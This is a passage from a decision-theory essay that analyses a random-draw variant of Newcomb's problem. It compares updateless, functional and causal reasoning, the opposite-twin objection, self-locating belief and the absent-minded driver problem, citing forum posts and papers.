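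Dai, commenting on the post, worried about a successor with more computing power than its precursor. Such a successor could simulate P and learn which program P really output, and would then have to reason from suppositions it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested that the successor should estimate E using only about as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the surplus to search through more candidates. This is a way to handle counterpossibles but does not solve the problem they pose, and Kosoy was still thinking about the question. The proposal shows that, on the origin view, a running program has to set aside what it could work out about its own code and deliberate with the knowledge its programmer had.

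### The programmer as precursor

Dai also noticed that the anti-Newcomb problem resembled an old unsolved one. If most agents in the universe follow UDT, then a UDT agent should be willing to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with an agent drawn at random from among them. But people are not yet UDT agents, so they might do better to build something that defects. If Omega draws the agent, this is very close to the problem in *Lucky Omega Problem*.

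In the random draw, the programmer is the precursor and the player's program is the successor. Let F again be the number of programs in the pool that take one box on equal input. For any program π that the programmer might submit, let c be the number of the N possible draws in which π, as the player's program, would take only one box. Then

E[U, given that P outputs π] = (FM + (N − c)K)/N

The programmer controls c but not F, so any π with c = 0 is best. An agent that uses equation (3) or (4) therefore takes both boxes on equal input. Under equation (1), F also rises if we suppose that A takes one box, because A is in the pool. So whether UDT recommends two boxes here depends on how we define UDT.

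An agent that uses the origin view can be certain that its code matches the sampled program's code and still take both boxes. It bases its choice on how the second copy came about, and its programmer's decision had no part in that.

### Copies that ought to cooperate

An agent that stops identifying itself by its code may lose the ability to cooperate with its copies. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* pointed out that quining lets an agent recognise exact copies of itself and cooperate with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter argued that an agent that defines itself by its origin will see a copy as a stranger and defect.

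Kosoy replied that two XDT agents will cooperate if their precursors are symmetric. If one precursor outputs a cooperator, the other does too, so the agents' choices are linked through their precursors. An agent that uses equation (4′) will also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, since it can select a UDT agent as its π. It will also cooperate with a copy made by Omega, whether Omega copied the successor after the precursor built it or copied the precursor and ran it again, because in both cases the precursor's decision bears on what the copy does.

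Kosoy does not extend this to a copy that exists by coincidence. Suppose two unconnected programmers happen to write the same program, and each receives utility according to the table in *Lucky Omega Problem*. If both copies define themselves by their origin, both defect, and each programmer gets 1 unit of utility instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation would have given them. That is a real drawback of the view. But neither programmer could influence the other, and given the other's program, each did better by sending a defector. The random draw is a milder case, because the sampled program has no programmer of its own and wins nothing, so no second party also loses by the refusal.

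### A good disposition and an irrational act

Someone who favours one box can accept everything so far about the programmer but deny that it settles what the running program should do. It might be wise to write p2, and p2 might still act irrationally when it receives equal input. David Gauthier and Derek Parfit argued over this possibility long before the forum posts.

Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from Hume in *Assure and Threaten*. My crops will be ready next week and yours a fortnight from now, and we would both gain by harvesting together. You will help me only if you believe I will help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would only leave me worse off. I am also a poor liar. If I always choose whatever is best for me from then on, I know I won't help you, so I can't sincerely promise to, and we both harvest alone.

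Gauthier concludes that an agent who reasons in this way is mistaken about its reasons. The best whole course of action I can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. I can't choose to give a sincere assurance and also choose to break it. So when the time comes, I have a good enough reason to help you, because helping you is part of the best course available. In his wider theory, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have, and universal precommitment has much the same structure.

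Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. In one of his examples, two people who can read each other's intentions are on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other. The victim does well to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made its life go better.

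In another example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man sensibly takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and needs no further convincing, so the burning achieves nothing. The burning comes from an advantageous disposition, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that this makes it rational. He regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a useful state.

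Parfit also argues against the claim that we should accept a theory of rationality because accepting it would benefit us. A demon might reward people for believing that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false. This is a fair criticism of universal precommitment as the posts state it. Their argument shows that having made the commitment would be useful, but it does not by itself show that an agent that never made it should act as if it had.

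But in Parfit's examples, being a threat-ignorer or a madman is useful because other people notice it and change their behaviour, and it would be just as useful if the act that harms the agent never followed. In the random draw, nobody notices anything about the player's program. Whatever Omega draws, the player wins the contents of the opaque box plus $1,000 if it takes both. The whole advantage of a disposition to take both boxes comes from the act of taking them, so the act can't be a side effect of the disposition. Gauthier's argument from sincerity doesn't carry over either, since the program has given no one an assurance, but the two-boxer doesn't need that argument.

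Parfit argues, against Gauthier, that each act should be assessed by its own expected benefit to the agent. If the running program knows that it is the player's program, and the opaque box is already full or empty, then taking both boxes is the better act by this standard, and it is also the better disposition. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the better act and the better disposition differ, because being a one-boxer pays more even though taking the second box would add $1,000. Gauthier's revised test doesn't count against taking both boxes here either, because when p2 receives equal input, p1 would have earned exactly as much in its place with the same draw.

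The distinction between a good disposition and a rational act doesn't by itself support taking one box. Anyone who uses it to defend one-boxing must first show that two-boxing on equal input is a bad act. That requires either that the sampled program's output would have changed along with the agent's own, or that the agent might be the sampled program, in which case taking one box puts the million in the player's box.

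## The case for one box from control of one's own code, and the opposite-twin objection

One argument for calling two-boxing on equal input a bad act is that the sampled program's output would have changed along with the agent's own. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* calls this the functional framing. It is the approach of FDT, in which the agent controls its function's output wherever the function runs.

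When the inputs are equal, Omega has already run the player's code on the same message the player receives, to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The player now runs that code again to choose. A deterministic program returns the same answer both times, so the agent is choosing between winning M and winning K.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about two psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know they reason the same way. A CDT agent observes that her choice can't affect her twin's, and defects. An FDT agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should end. If it ends in cooperation, they both get the million, so she cooperates. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein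 and Soares say that you control your twin's algorithm by controlling your own, because they are the same algorithm.

Twins usually resemble each other because they share a history, whereas Omega hit on the player's program by luck. This makes no difference to an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who finds two working calculators on different sides of the universe and suspects that humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. Both displays still depend on the same sum. (On Kosoy's view, where an agent identifies itself by its precursor, the origin of the second copy matters a great deal.)

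The functional argument is also compatible with the programmer's arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Someone who can rewrite one of the two after the copying should make it defect, but someone who writes the algorithm both will run should make it cooperate. In the random draw, the programmer can change only the player's program, whereas the running program, according to the functional argument, determines what both programs do.

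### The opposite twin

A commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* objected that the functional framing is "sneaking something in". The agent controls its own program, but not whichever program Omega draws.

The commenter considers the agent's influence from before the draw. For every policy the agent might follow, the pool contains an *opposite twin*, a program that follows the exact opposite policy and that Omega is equally likely to draw. If the agent takes one box on equal input, the opaque box is full when Omega draws the agent's program and empty when Omega draws the twin. The commenter concludes that these effects cancel exactly. The agent can claim to control the box only by assuming that Omega drew the agent's own program.

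The commenter thinks an agent can never get rid of its opposite twin, because the agent is itself part of the pool that Omega draws from. If the agent tries to escape by behaving differently towards its twin, the resulting program has an opposite twin of its own, and a further change would produce another.

The commenter is right about the regress, but escaping from the twin wouldn't help the agent. Omega fills the box according to what the twin does when it receives equal input, regardless of how the player's program treats the twin. A player whose twin comes up gets unequal input, takes both boxes, and wins as much as anyone could from that draw. In the revised version, the player's program only learns "YES" or "NO", so it couldn't tell its twin from any other program. The objection therefore depends on the claim that the effects cancel.

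### Net influence on the box

A short calculation shows when they would cancel. Suppose the agent takes both boxes on unequal input, as everyone agrees it should. We calculate how its expected winnings over all possible draws would change if it took one box instead of two on equal input.

The answer depends on what the other programs in the pool would do under that supposition. Let w₀ be the probability that Omega draws exactly the agent's program. Let w₊ be the probability that it draws a *follower*, a different program whose output on the same input would change in the same direction as the agent's. Let w₋ be the probability that it draws an *opposite*, a program whose output would change in the reverse direction. Each remaining program would do the same thing whatever the agent did.

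| Omega draws | Probability | Winnings if the agent one-boxes on equal input | Winnings if it two-boxes on equal input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | w₀ | M | K | M − K |
| A follower | w₊ | M + K | K | M |
| An opposite | w₋ | K | M + K | −M |
| Any other program | the rest | f(a) + K | f(a) + K | 0 |

The expected gain from taking one box on equal input is therefore

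w₀(M − K) + (w₊ − w₋)M

which is the same as

(w₀ + w₊ − w₋)M − w₀K.

The sum in brackets is the agent's net influence on the box. The agent gives up K only if Omega draws the agent's own program, but it affects the million whenever Omega draws that program, a follower or an opposite. One-boxing is better if the net influence exceeds w₀K/M, which is w₀/1000 with these prizes.

The expected-value argument in the ordinary Newcomb's problem has a similar form. One-boxing gains (2r − 1)M − K if the predictor is right with probability r, and 2r − 1 is the net influence. But the ordinary one-boxer always gives up K, just as a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gives up the gain from defecting. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that does the same as you 90 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from the Programmer's game, cooperating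 is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Defecting would be better if the opponent matched you less than 75 per cent of the time. A far weaker connection can justify one-boxing in the random draw, because the agent so rarely has to give up K.

### Three ways to fill in the weights

Suppose first that only the agent's exact program counts, so that w₊ and w₋ are both zero. The gain from one-boxing is then w₀(M − K), which is positive. In a uniform pool of N programs, it equals $999,000/N.

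This average covers every draw, including those in which Omega draws some other program. So the agent can prefer one box without assuming that Omega drew its program, contrary to what the commenter said. Another commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* concluded that a program that knows Omega runs the experiment for every program should also take one box, though only "by a ridiculously small margin".

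Suppose the opposites exactly balance everything else, so that w₀ + w₊ = w₋. The agent then has no net influence, and the gain is −w₀K, so taking two boxes is better. This is the situation the objection describes. The pool of two programs is an example if the other program always does the opposite of the agent's. In that case w₀ and w₋ are both one half, and the formula gives two boxes the same $500 lead as before.

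The balance between followers and opposites has to be extremely precise. In a uniform pool with n₊ followers (not counting the agent's own program) and n₋ opposites, the gain from one-boxing is ((1 + n₊ − n₋)M − K)/N. If the opposites outnumber the followers by one, the agent loses K/N by one-boxing. If the two numbers are equal, it gains (M − K)/N, so a single program can change which choice is better, even in an astronomically large pool.

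The third possibility is that followers outweigh opposites, which might happen if Omega's draw favours short programs. *Lucky Omega Problem* introduces a draw of this kind partly so that the Agent needn't worry about running inside a larger program that reverses its choice. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, the Agent's code plus ten bits of reversing code is 1,024 times less likely than the Agent's code alone. A program that runs the Agent and passes on its answer unchanged needs no reversing code, so it will tend to be shorter and more probable than one that reverses the answer. If w₊ is at least as large as w₋, one-boxing gains at least w₀(M − K).

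The function that returns a program's source code also helps, because it can let an Agent see that it is inside a reversing program. The Agent can then choose the opposite of what it wants, so that the program as a whole does what the Agent wanted and a would-be opposite behaves as a follower.

However, a bias towards short programs makes opposites less probable only if they need extra code. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility contains an instruction such as "max". Replacing it with "min" produces a program of the same length that does the same calculation but picks the worst action. If we count this program as an opposite, it is as probable as the agent itself. The bias makes it more plausible that followers outweigh opposites, but doesn't guarantee it.

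### The programmer's answer stays the same

The programmer should submit p2 in all three cases. In the following examples, Omega draws the agent's own program with probability 0.1. When the programmer compares p1 with p2, Omega also draws p1 with probability 0.1.

| | w₀ | w₊ | w₋ | Running program's gain from one-boxing on equal input | Programmer's gain from submitting p1 instead of p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
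| Only the exact program counts | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | $99,900 | −$100 |
| Opposites balance the rest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Followers outweigh opposites | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | $199,900 | −$100 |

The last column never changes because w₊ and w₋ describe what other programs would do if the agent's program gave a different output. The programmer doesn't need to consider that, because every program in the pool, including the followers and opposites, keeps its output whichever program the programmer submits. The earlier proof that p2 is best therefore still applies.

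In the third example, the programmer should hope that the agent and its followers are all one-boxers, because one-boxers fill the box more often. The best program to submit would still be p2, which collects both the million they put there and the extra thousand.

In the balanced example, the running program and the programmer get the same figure because F, the number of one-boxers in the pool, stays the same in both calculations. If the running program changed its own output, each one-boxer added to the pool would be offset by the loss of another.

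### Doing the opposite and depending on the agent

The objection has a gap. A program that does the opposite of mine wouldn't necessarily change its output if mine changed, and only programs that would do so count towards w₋.

Given the same input, p2 does the opposite of p1, but only by coincidence. p2 is just an instruction to take both boxes, and nothing in it refers to p1 or repeats any reasoning that p1 might do. If p1 had taken both boxes, we would have no reason to think that p2 would have taken one. In the example from Yudkowsky and Soares, two calculators are both pink by coincidence, and two calculators can also differ in colour by coincidence. If one is pink and the other green, buying a green one instead of the pink one wouldn't have turned the other pink.

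The phrase "my opposite twin" makes the gap easy to miss. It refers to some two-boxer in the pool if I am a one-boxer, and to some one-boxer if I am a two-boxer. When I compare the two options, every program in the pool keeps its output, but the phrase switches from one program to another, which can look as if a single twin had changed its output. That comparison is the programmer's, and the programmer has no influence on the box in any pool, with or without twins.

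Some programs would change in the reverse direction, such as one that runs the agent's code and then returns the other answer. *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows for loose connections of this sort. A program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output, or that matches the agent on some inputs but not others, is still logically related to the agent.

This allows a better version of the objection, at least for a uniform draw. Any program whose output depends on the agent's can be changed by swapping the phrases "take 1 box" and "take 2 boxes" wherever it outputs them. The new program is usually about as long and as fast as the original, so it should also be in the pool. The swap turns a follower into an opposite and vice versa, and repeating it restores the original, so the dependent programs form pairs of one follower and one opposite. The agent's own program is also paired with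 an opposite. If the pairing is complete, then w₀ + w₊ = w₋, and the agent should take both boxes.

This version explains why the two sides might balance exactly, but it assumes that the agent's own partner depends on the agent. The partner does the same reasoning and differs only in the last step. When the agent considers a different output, it might suppose that its reasoning reached a different conclusion, in which case the partner's output would also change. Or it might suppose only that this exact program returned something else, and then the partner's output could stay the same. Since one program can reverse the verdict, the agent needs to know which supposition is right.

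MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that such questions have no answer. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator is running a different algorithm if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive" there. According to MacAskill, no further fact about the machines settles the matter. FDT might therefore recommend one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

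In the random draw, Omega's rules determine what each phrase does to the opaque box, so the agent's partner does have the opposite effect. But the rules don't determine whether the partner is running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill intends the objection to apply to the ordinary Newcomb's problem too, even when the predictor simulates the agent. The objection is less worrying there, because the predictor is trying to reproduce the agent's choice and there is no pool of reversed copies to consider. MacAskill also complains that a tiny change in the world can abruptly switch FDT's advice, and the random draw is an extreme case of this.

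Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that this part of the theory is missing. If an opponent does the same thing as the agent 80 per cent of the time, its behaviour plainly depends on the agent's algorithm. They ask what happens to algorithms that correlate with the agent's but never refer to it, and say that a satisfactory theory would have to cover every other algorithm in the world. Without such a theory, neither side can calculate w₊ and w₋ for a realistic pool.

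### Can a program "change logic"?

The joke that p2 would have to "change logic itself" to take one box is a challenge to the whole functional argument. If a program's output is already a mathematical fact, it's hard to see how the program could control it.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, answers that a program can determine a fact about its output without altering any fact. Nesov describes Newcomb's problem as a world program with no inputs, so its code completely fixes its result. The code of the predictor inside this world doesn't resemble the agent's, but the agent knows that the two compute the same output. The agent can learn what that output is only by making its decision. But it can prove that if it returns 1, the world program returns $1,000,000, and if it returns 2, the world program returns $1,000, so it returns 1.

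One half of the statement is true only because its "if" clause is false. The other half, about the action that the agent really takes, describes what the agent gets. The agent can't normally prove in advance which half is which, so both options look consistent while it is deciding. At no point does it change logic. Its deliberation is part of the computation whose result was always going to be 1. (The predictor in this example is also a pure follower, since its code differs from the agent's and its output is the same.)

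This defence works for a program that considers both options and then chooses, but the joke is about p2, which does not. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same difficulty with a program that always returns "Low", and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. The program provably never returns "Med" or "High", so anything follows from supposing that it does. A version of UDT that relies on such proofs may then recommend "Med" even though "High" has a higher payoff.

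The joke is therefore right about p2 but doesn't apply to a program that reasons. The functional argument is best read as advice to a reasoning program that has received equal input and has not yet settled on an answer. The fixed programs p1 and p2 are useful for calculating what each answer would pay, but neither has a decision to make.

We might be able to avoid impossible suppositions. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two readings of the question "What would happen if my decision algorithm recommended something else?" "My decision algorithm" might mean the particular function I actually run, in which case I'm supposing something impossible. Or it might mean whichever algorithm I happened to have, and I could have had a different one. Kocurek points out that most people don't know their own algorithm, so the second reading suits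 them better. It also gives the verdicts that supporters of FDT want in the standard problems, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

But the second reading gives a different answer in the random draw. In the ordinary problem, the predictor studies whatever algorithm I have, so if I'd had a different one, the prediction would have been about that one. Omega's draw doesn't depend on which program I am. If I had been a different program, Omega would still have drawn the same one, and I would have received unequal input. This reading therefore leads back to the programmer's comparison, and I should prefer to be a two-boxer. The functional case for one box needs the impossible supposition that this very code returned a different answer.

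Kocurek accepts that this kind of supposition may matter for artificial agents, because they may have access to their own source code, as the Agent in *Lucky Omega Problem* does. Kocurek also thinks we can make sense of the impossible, for example by temporarily reinterpreting the terms we use to describe it. I could pretend that the name of my function stood for a different function, and work out what follows wherever the name occurs. A program that calls my function would then behave differently, but one whose output merely happens to differ from mine would not. This supports the distinction that the opposite-twin objection overlooks. But Kocurek adds that the context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, so the method doesn't tell us how to treat the agent's reversed partner.

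### Entanglement with a whole decision procedure

The "logical approach" in *Lucky Omega Problem* extends the Agent's influence beyond its exact copy to every program that implements the same decision procedure, because the Agent is logically entangled with all of them. The pool contains many such programs, and the Programmer's expected utility before the draw is higher if they all cooperate. On this approach, the Agent should therefore cooperate.

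In the formula, this approach adds followers to the agent's own program. With the Programmer's game payoffs, M is 2 and K is 1, so cooperation gains w₀ + 2w₊ if there are no opposites. Like the simpler argument from the exact copy, this calculation covers all the draws, so its case for cooperation doesn't depend on first conditioning on the "YES" message. That makes it harder to dismiss as the result of using different probabilities from the programmer's.

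Its weakness is that it leaves out w₋. A random draw can produce programs that use the Agent's decision procedure with the opposite aim, and these will defect when the Agent's reasoning favours cooperation. With them included, the gain is w₀ + 2(w₊ − w₋), which is negative if opposites exceed followers by more than half of w₀. The post gives no argument that followers are more common. If the draw favours simple programs and a helpful aim takes less code to state than a harmful one, there is some reason to expect more followers than opposites, but the difference in code could be as small as a minus sign.

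### Which answer updateless theory gives

The formula allows UDT to recommend either answer, although both posts say that UDT recommends two boxes, or defection in the later version. One commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* agreed and didn't see what was weird about that recommendation.

Soares and Fallenstein say UDT combines two ideas. The first is to select a whole policy without updating on observations. The second is to evaluate a policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm follows it everywhere the algorithm runs. An agent could adopt only the first idea and consider just what its policy would physically cause. This updateless version of CDT would take both boxes in the random draw, because the player's policy has no causal effect on the sampled program. Universal precommitment gives the same advice. An agent that also adopts the second idea has to consider what its policy implies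 about the programs in the pool, so its choice depends on its net influence.

A case called retro blackmail motivates the second idea. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the AI will pay. An updateless CDT agent reasons that nothing it does can affect a copy that already exists, so it pays, and the researcher can exploit it. A UDT agent supposes that if it refuses, the copy will too, so it refuses and never receives the threat. Here the AI's programmer would also want it to refuse, because the researcher copied the code the programmer wrote. In the random draw, Omega didn't copy anything, so the programmer's preference and the second idea can conflict.

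McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalizes UDT1.1. The agent's "mathematical intuition" must assign a probability to every possible history of the world programs, supposing that the agent follows a given policy. The probabilities for each policy must add up to one, but the theory leaves open where they come from.

For a uniform random draw, the intuition has to supply just one quantity. Let F₁ be the number of one-boxers that the agent expects the pool to contain if it takes one box on equal input, and let F₂ be the number it expects if it takes both. Assuming that it takes both boxes on unequal input, one-boxing on equal input gains

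((F₁ − F₂)M − K)/N.

Taking one box is better if F₁ − F₂ is greater than K/M, which is 0.001. If an agent's intuition is that its choice changes only its own program's output, it expects one extra one-boxer and takes one box. It takes both boxes if its intuition is that enough opposites would also change to keep the total fixed, because it then expects no extra one-boxers.

A commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* suggested handling the game with UDT1.1, which chooses the responses to all pairs of numbers together. That doesn't settle the matter, because considering the unequal pairs adds only the undisputed conclusion that the agent should take both boxes when it receives one. The sampled program never receives an unequal pair, so the agent doesn't need to coordinate its two responses, unlike in the coin example. UDT1 and UDT1.1 give the same answer here if they use the same mathematical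 intuition.

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on turning UDT into a practical algorithm, similarly objects that a UDT1.1 agent needs an enormous amount of information about how its environment would respond to each policy, and that the usual puzzles simply include this in their descriptions. Newcomb's problem, for example, specifies that the predictor will foresee whatever the agent does. The description of the random draw gives the probability that Omega will draw each program, but not how the other programs' outputs would change if the agent's output changed.

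Kosoy's definition of UDT removes the ambiguity by having the agent suppose different things about what its precursor wrote, and it recommends two boxes. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the agent choose the output of its source code wherever that code runs, which gives more support to one box. Under that definition, an exact copy of the agent in the pool counts without further argument. Someone who thinks that opposites cancel the copy's effect still has to show that the opposites depend on the agent, and that they balance the copy and its followers to within a thousandth of the copy's own weight.

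## The case for one box from uncertainty about which run one is

A causal decision theorist can reject the functional argument and still take one box, because the player's program and the sampled program receive equal input, so neither can determine which one it is. If it is the player's program, taking one box costs K. If it is the sampled program, taking one box causes Omega to put M in the player's box, and this is ordinary causation.

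Scott Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, made this argument about the original Newcomb's problem. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. You could base your choice of boxes on any childhood memory you liked, so a predictor that never gets the choice wrong must be able to work out everything else about you. It must therefore be running a copy of you, and you can't tell whether you are the copy, because the copy would do whatever you did to check. One reader objected that the predictor only has to foresee which box you pick, and that this might involve only a small part of your brain. That objection doesn't apply to the random draw, because Omega runs the sampled program's code.

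A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is. An agent can know every other fact about the world and still not know these. The program, for example, might know that Omega has drawn its code and that the code will run twice, but not know which run it is.

Let c be the probability that the agent gives to being the sampled program. Taking one box then gains cM − (1 − c)K. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate this for an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the player. If c is one half, one-boxing gains $499,500. It is better whenever c is greater than K/(M + K), which is 1 in 1,001 here. In the Programmer's game, where M is 2 and K is 1, the agent should cooperate if c is greater than one third.

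In this argument, as Cooper and colleagues point out, the agent affects either its own act or the prediction but never both, whereas in the functional argument it affects both. This makes the required supposition less strange. The agent can suppose that a hardware fault flips the output of this one run and work out what the fault would cause, instead of asking what would be true if its code returned a different answer everywhere.

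### Counting the runs

Both posts treat a program that receives the message "equal" as almost certainly the sampled program. *Lucky Omega Problem* argues that this is because the player's program receives that message very rarely. This reasoning doesn't account for how likely this particular program was to be the sampled program or the player's program.

Suppose the agent knows that its programmer submitted it. It was then certain to be the player's program and had a 1/N chance of also being the sampled program. The player's program gets equal input with probability 1/N, and the sampled program always gets it. The agent should therefore expect 1/N runs on equal input in each role, so the two roles are equally likely given equal input. Both runs happen if Omega draws this program, and neither happens otherwise.

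The near-certainty is correct if the player's program is also picked at random from the pool. Any given program then has a 1/N chance of being sampled, but only a 1/N² chance of being both the player's program and the sampled one.

| How the player's program is selected | Expected runs on equal input as the sampled program | Expected runs on equal input as the player's program | Odds of being the sampled program |
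|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be this program | 1/N | 1/N | 1 to 1 |
| A second random draw | 1/N | 1/N² | N to 1 |

More generally, suppose this program had probability β of being the player's program, independently of Omega's draw. The odds of being the sampled program rather than the player are then 1 to β, so the probability of being the sampled program is 1/(1 + β), which is at least one half. Omega's chance of drawing this program cancels out, so the odds are the same even if the draw favours short programs.

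A commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* complained that every method of selecting the player makes a different problem, and the table supports the complaint. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, however, the Programmer sends the Agent every time. An Agent that believes this should put β close to 1 and think the odds about even. It should still cooperate, because half of 2 is more than half of 1. But odds of N to 1 would have made the argument far too strong, since a program should then take one box even if the second box held thousands of times as much as the first might hold. At even odds, it should take one box only if M is greater than K, which is also the condition in the functional argument when only the exact copy counts.

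The argument depends on both roles getting the same message. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. Each can see which twin they are, so a causal reasoner defects, even if the twins are certain to choose the same. The essay *Can you control the past?* treats deterministic twins as a counterexample to CDT and denies that uncertainty about who you are can save the theory.

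In the random draw, though, removing the uncertainty would remove the conflict. If Omega told each run its role, a program could take one box when run as the sampled program and both boxes when run as the player's program. The player would then win M + K if Omega drew that program, and f(a) + K on any other draw. No program could do better, so the programmer would have no reason to prefer p2.

### Whose winnings count

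The sampled program never receives any money, so it isn't obvious why it should care what Omega puts in the box. Aaronson replied to a reader that even a simulated person's goal is, by assumption, to maximise the real person's earnings. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* similarly stipulates that utility is the money b gets, whatever program b is. The argument for taking one box depends on this assumption. The next table shows a causal reasoner's expected gain from taking one box, given the odds just calculated.

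| What the program values | Player's program known to be this one | Player's program drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| The player's winnings, whoever the player is | (M − K)/2 | (NM − K)/(N + 1) |
| The player's winnings, if the player has its code | (M − K)/2 | (M − K)/(N + 1) |
| The money that this very run collects | −K/2 | −K/(N + 1) |
| Its own code's winnings minus those of other programs | (M − K)/2 | −((N − 2)M + K)/(N + 1) |

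A program that cares only about what this run collects should take both boxes, because it gains nothing from filling someone else's box. If it cares about what any player with its code collects, it should take one box. When the player is drawn at random, however, taking one box gains it very little, because the million will probably go to a player with different code.

The last row comes from a commenter who thought the programmer preferred p2 because they wanted to outscore other programs. If the player is chosen at random, a sampled program that takes one box will almost certainly give a million dollars to a rival, so a competitive program should take both. With two programs in the pool, each is equally likely to get the million, and only the loss of K/3 remains. If the player is known to be this program, even a competitive program should take one box, since it receives the million.

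The author denied that the programmer is competitive, and the proof that p2 is better doesn't require the programmer to be. The programmer compares p1 with p2 because one of them will collect the money, and the programmer wants as much of it as possible. Given this stipulated aim, the causal argument favours one box in the first row, however the player is selected.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists have a simpler problem in which an agent doesn't know which of its own choices it is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a driver whose route home passes two intersections that look the same. Leaving the highway at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At an intersection, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Arbital's *Absent-Minded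 Driver dilemma* notes that the two choices are correlated, as in Newcomb-like problems, but only because of the driver's memory.

The driver can't plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but can plan to continue with some probability p at each. The expected value of the plan is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

A driver following this plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips. Counting the expected visits, a driver who arrives at an intersection should think it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, and the second with probability 2/5.

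A causal reasoner changes only the present choice and assumes that any choice at the other intersection will follow the plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) illustrates this rule with the driver. Under the rule, turning off at one intersection doesn't cause any change in behaviour at the other.

| | At the first intersection (3/5) | At the second intersection (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
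| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |

The 2 in the top row is the expected value of a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1. Continuing and exiting are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

A driver who imagines changing both choices together, while keeping the same beliefs, gets a different answer. If q is the new probability of continuing, the expected value seems to be

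(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 at the original 2/3. But a driver who always followed the new plan would average only 1 per trip instead of 4/3. The formula wrongly counts the choice at the second intersection twice, because the first bracket already covers the whole trip and the second bracket adds that choice again. Adjusting the beliefs to fit the new plan doesn't fix this. The process settles at q = 4/9, which averages 32/27 per trip, still less than 4/3.

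*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post that defends combining evidential choice with beliefs of this kind, lists double-counting among the usual objections. An evidential reasoner can avoid it by taking the probability of each whole trip and dividing it equally between the intersections on that trip. With p at 2/3, this gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/5. Changing both choices together then no longer double-counts, because dividing by the number of intersections cancels the extra counting. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly pairs causal reasoning with counting visits, which it calls generalized thirding, and evidential reasoning with generalized double halving. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which studies algorithms for these problems, uses the causal pairing.

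Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's two points of view were inconsistent. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but that this creates no paradox. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best at the intersection. The causal calculation above supports this, in that the driver cannot do better by changing a single choice.

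For a program known to be the player's, the two ways of forming beliefs agree. Its two runs on the same input belong to the same draw, so both ways give each run probability one half. The absent-minded driver problem still matters because the agreement between planning and acting holds in general, but the random draw appears to break it.

### Taylor's theorem

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when an agent counts runs, any policy that is best to choose in advance also passes the causal test. Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves the same result in a setting that includes Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, as long as the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

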